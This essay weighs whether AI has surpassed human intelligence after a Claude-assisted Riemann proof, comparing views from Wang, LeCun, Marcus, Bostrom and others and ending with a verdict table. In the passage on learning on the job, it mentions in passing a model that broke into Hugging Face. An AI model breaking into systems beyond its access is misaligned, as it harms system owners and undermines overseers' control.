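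Whether machines have surpassed mathematicians also depends on what counts as doing mathematics. Maksym Radziwiłł, of New York University, said that the object of mathematics is "really the question 'why?'" and that the Riemann proof doesn't answer it at all. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof. Rubinstein is trying to write an explanation that people can follow, with help from three AI systems, but his second draft ran to 265 pages and was still incomplete. Machines may already be better than people at finding out what is true, but the best mathematicians are probably still better at making other mathematicians understand why.

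### Whether one proof tells us about other fields

Wang thinks it does. Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...'* sets out his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Proving the Riemann hypothesis is the greatest intellectual feat ever achieved. Next to it, he writes, many physicists would call the atomic bomb "a homework problem".
2. The hardest intellectual problems in nearly every other field are easier.
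3. A machine that helped to solve the hardest problem therefore has enough intelligence for the easier ones.
4. All that keeps machines from outperforming the best humans everywhere is "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".

He supports the last step with a precedent. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model began to excel at the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for teenagers. He says its hardest questions take more intellect than everyday programming or business. Models still lacked practical knowledge and the ability to work independently. Developers made up much of that gap over the next two years, and by late 2026 AI had "nearly" solved coding.

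The second step is the weak point because it ranks all problems by a single kind of difficulty. The problems that are hard for people are often different from those that are hard for machines. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, when no robot could reliably have set up the pieces on an unfamiliar board. So although the Riemann hypothesis is harder than medicine for people, we can't infer much about which is harder for a machine.

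The precedent also fits a narrower conclusion. In competition mathematics, programming and formal proof, a computer can quickly check the answer, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts and reward those that succeed. Nobody can check a screenplay or a foreign policy this way. In October, after OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the system behind them might be a real step towards AGI, or might just exploit a field where answers can be verified, "with no generality whatsoever". OpenAI had said too little about its method for outsiders to tell which.

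Yudkowsky also distinguishes between what can and can't be tested, but he is much more worried about what can. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi quotes him as saying that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", including making better AI. If so, machines could design successors that help them with everything else. This is a forecast of an intelligence explosion, and it doesn't show that machines have already surpassed human intelligence.

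Wang's account implies that machine intelligence hasn't yet superseded human intelligence, at least when compared with the best humans. Know-how and experimentation are much of what makes somebody the best surgeon or chemist, and a machine without them can't yet do the work as well. If the remaining gaps took as long to close as the ones after December 2024, machines would outperform the best humans everywhere in about late 2028. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, gave a shorter estimate in October, saying that a superintelligent system could be a year to 18 months away, according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026). Neither estimate puts superintelligence in 2026.

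### Things that ordinary people still do better

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, answered Musk within hours. He wrote that we supposedly have superintelligence but still don't have "level-5" self-driving cars, which need no human help in any conditions. Most 17-year-olds learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice, whereas developers have billions of hours of recordings to train on. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training, and called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence".

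Some readers replied that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. Others replied that driverless taxis already carry passengers and drive better than people do. Judged by performance, machines have surpassed people at driving on the roads those taxis use if the taxis are safer there than the average driver, though perhaps not in a snowstorm on an unmarked track. Many 17-year-olds would also struggle in those conditions, so level 5 may require more than the average adult can do.

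The reply that human drivers have had 17 years of training is fair, but it doesn't explain the difference. Seventeen years of waking life is about 100,000 hours, most of it unrelated to driving, and a billion hours of driving is 10,000 times as much. LeCun's comparison is strong evidence that people learn to drive far more efficiently than machines do. It is also evidence against superintelligence if efficient learning is part of intelligence, as Chollet thinks, but not if it is only a way of acquiring intelligence.

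His remark about robots raises a different difficulty, because no one has a clean way to separate physical skill from judgement. An eight-year-old who clears a table uses eyes, hands and balance, but also judges which glass will tip over. A definition that covers only cognitive tasks can exclude the hands but must still include that judgement. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, gave Live Science a similar assessment, saying that current systems are very good at coding or mathematical proofs but that commonsense reasoning "is really not so good".

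The average adult's clearest advantage over current AI may be learning on the job. Riemer and Peter observe that the model that broke into Hugging Face was unchanged afterwards. The Week reports that Bostrom told Business Insider that using current AI is like working with a brilliant and very well-educated recruit for whom it is "always their first day at the job". An average employee who starts out much less capable might be more useful after a year. Developers can let a model keep notes and read them later, which helps, but a person who needed notes to remember what their job was would have a serious memory problem.

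### A test of learning new skills

The ARC-AGI puzzles, a well-known test from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, are designed to measure learning directly. They present visual problems that a system has not met in training, so it has to work out new skills. People generally score close to 100%, but the best model had reached only 30.2% by 24 July. Live Science used this gap as evidence against Altman and Musk.

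The score dates from the day before Altman's podcast remark, so it is fair evidence against the remark if he meant that machines had surpassed ordinary people at everything. It is weaker evidence against Musk's November post, because developers had four more months to improve their models. The test also can't show a clear lead for machines, because people already score close to 100% and even a perfect machine would score only slightly higher.

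Another test, Humanity's Last Exam, has about 2,500 PhD-level questions across a broad range of subjects. Most adults would fail it badly because it requires knowledge that takes people years to acquire. A machine could therefore score far above the average adult on this exam and still score far below them on the puzzles, which require working something out on the spot.

### Whether anyone would notice the crossing

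Bostrom suspects that we might not know when we had entered the singularity. He compares it to falling into a large black hole, where a traveller who crosses the event horizon is cut off from the rest of the universe forever, yet everything "still seems the same as before". The comparison suits a point of no return, such as losing the ability to control machines. It suits the intelligence-based definition less well, because people can regularly test machines, whereas the traveller has no instrument that can detect the horizon.

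Seth thinks we will be able to identify the singularity only in hindsight. He said that an exponential curve looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind from wherever one stands. He is right about the mathematics, because if a score doubles every year, next year's gain always equals the present score. Every year therefore seems to be the one in which everything changes, so feeling that we are at a turning point is not evidence that we are. But an exponential curve can still pass a fixed level on a particular date. A score that starts at 1 and doubles every year passes 100 in its seventh year, and people who have agreed to use 100 as the human baseline can notice this at the time.

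The Riemann proof was a small trial of how this might happen. Forecasters on the website Metaculus had expected a proof in 2035, and in July they had still expected one in the 2040s. About five weeks before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao suggested "maybe 2050". Hardly anyone expected the proof so soon, which is consistent with Vinge's 1993 statement that the event which set off the Singularity would probably be unexpected, "perhaps even to the researchers involved". Yet specialists needed only a day to confirm the proof once Alpöge had released it.

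Most fields, however, have no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. If a machine gave better advice on economic policy than any economist, its recommendations would differ from the experts', and for years nobody could be sure whether it was wiser or wrong. People could recognise that machines had surpassed humans soon after it happened in chess or mathematics, but only much later in subjects where judging expert work requires expertise.

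Companies may also know about the crossing before everyone else. Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, and by his own timeline he had the most general form of the result on 16 November, four days before he published it. A company with commercial or security reasons for silence could wait much longer. Outsiders would then date the crossing to the announcement, although under the definition it would have happened when the machine became capable enough.

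People also change their minds about what would convince them. Seth calls the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation, "a test of human gullibility rather than machine intelligence", and notes that the benchmark has moved as people have become harder or easier to convince. Yudkowsky says that the Riemann hypothesis was the mathematical result people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. When the proof came, Musk took it as proof of superintelligence, while Marcus saw it as the work of a talented man with a good tool, so writing down a test beforehand helps only if people also write down what they will conclude from the result.

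### Disagreements about words and about facts

Musk and LeCun disagree largely about what "superintelligence" means. LeCun doesn't dispute that the proof exists, and Musk doesn't claim in his post that a robot can match an eight-year-old. They could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether the word fits a system that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis but needs far more practice than a teenager to learn to drive. LeCun is right under Bostrom's 1998 definition, which requires a lead over humans in practically every field, and Musk gives no other definition in his post that would support his claim.

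A VentureBeat article of 27 November states that we are not yet in a "post-human Singularity", because human researchers still choose the problems and have to make sense of the answers. The same sentence adds that "the threshold has clearly been crossed". These claims could both be true if they refer to different thresholds, but the sentence mentions only one.

Altman and Marcus also address different questions, and their claims do not contradict each other. Altman says that a gradual process has begun, while Marcus denies that a machine has surpassed the best human at everything.

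Some of the other disagreements are about facts, and evidence could settle them. One is whether Claude could have found the proof with a less gifted partner or with none. Another is whether ability in mathematics carries over to other fields. Wang expects it to once developers have filled in the practical knowledge, while Marcus thinks we have no evidence yet that it does. The next few years will probably show who is closer to being right. Evidence could also show whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers in the same conditions, and whether models that keep notes can learn a job as well as a new employee does.

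Riemer and Peter's objection to ranking machine and human intelligence on a single scale is neither a factual dispute nor only a verbal one. They know roughly what today's systems can do, and further tests wouldn't change their minds. They refuse to give an overall verdict because it would require weights, and nobody has shown which weights are correct. This objection doesn't apply to the weakest and strongest readings of "superseded", because we can see without any weighting that machines beat people at some tasks and that they don't yet beat the best people at all of them.

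The table gives a verdict for each of five readings of the definition, as of early December 2026. The verdicts in the middle rows are the least certain because no one has tested machines against ordinary adults on anything close to a complete list of cognitive tasks.

| "Machine intelligence has superseded human intelligence" means that machines outperform | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
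| the best humans at some tasks | Yes, for decades | Arithmetic and chess |
| the average adult at most cognitive tasks done on a computer | Probably yes | Mathematics, writing code, drafting contracts and explaining diagnoses |
| the average adult at every cognitive task | Probably not | Learning on the job, common sense, and judgement in the physical world |
| the best expert in every field | No | Most of Marcus's ten tasks, and the know-how that Wang says machines still lack |
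| humanity working together, at every task | No | The Riemann proof still needed a human partner, and Musk himself expects this crossing in about 2031 |
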